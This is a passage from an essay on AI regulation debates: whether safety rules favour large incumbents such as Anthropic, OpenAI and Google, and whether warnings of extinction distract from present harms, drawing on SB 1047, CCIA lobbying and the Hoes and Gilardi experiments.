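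But bills often exempt small firms. The FRONTIER Act introduced in July covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which they would have had little reason to do if strict safety rules reliably protected them from smaller rivals.

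The effect of a speed limit depends on whom it covers. In another made-up example, a leader is six months ahead and a new rule halves its rate of progress. If the follower can continue at full speed until it reaches the frontier, it catches up in 12 months. If the rule slows both equally, the follower never closes the gap. Amodei's critics should therefore check which version he supports, because a limit on every company could preserve Anthropic's lead, while a limit on the leader alone would erase it.

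Big companies also disagree about which rules they want. The trade group CCIA, which represents large technology companies, has lobbied for a national standard that overrides state laws, while Amodei opposes broad federal override, as Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The argument about incumbents' advantage is therefore a good reason to examine the rules a company proposes, but it doesn't explain risk warnings in general very well.

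### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

More than 100 trade unions, charities and academics signed an open letter before the 2023 summit in Britain, calling the summit a missed opportunity. They complained that the government had marginalised the workers and communities already affected by AI. Many critics of the extinction statement similarly argued that talk of future catastrophe distracts from discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs.

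Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three preregistered experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the US and Britain to see news headlines about catastrophic AI risk, AI's immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

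The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the argument, that one fear pushes the other out of people's minds. They can't rule out that one risk crowds out the other among policymakers. A survey respondent can worry about both, but a minister has to choose an agenda for a two-day summit, and an official who spends a year on extinction can't spend the same year on discrimination. The participants also saw only a few headlines, so the results may not apply to months of coverage.

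American politics in late 2026 gives little support to the argument that warnings of extinction draw attention away from other AI issues. After weeks of headlines about extinction, voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm expects the new Congress to work on energy costs, workers' welfare and civil rights as well as the safety of frontier models. Fear of catastrophe may have helped these other issues by making AI more prominent. But congressional time is limited, and Congress may not act on all these plans. Counting the hearings and completed bills on each subject before and after September 2026 would test the argument better than counting proposals.
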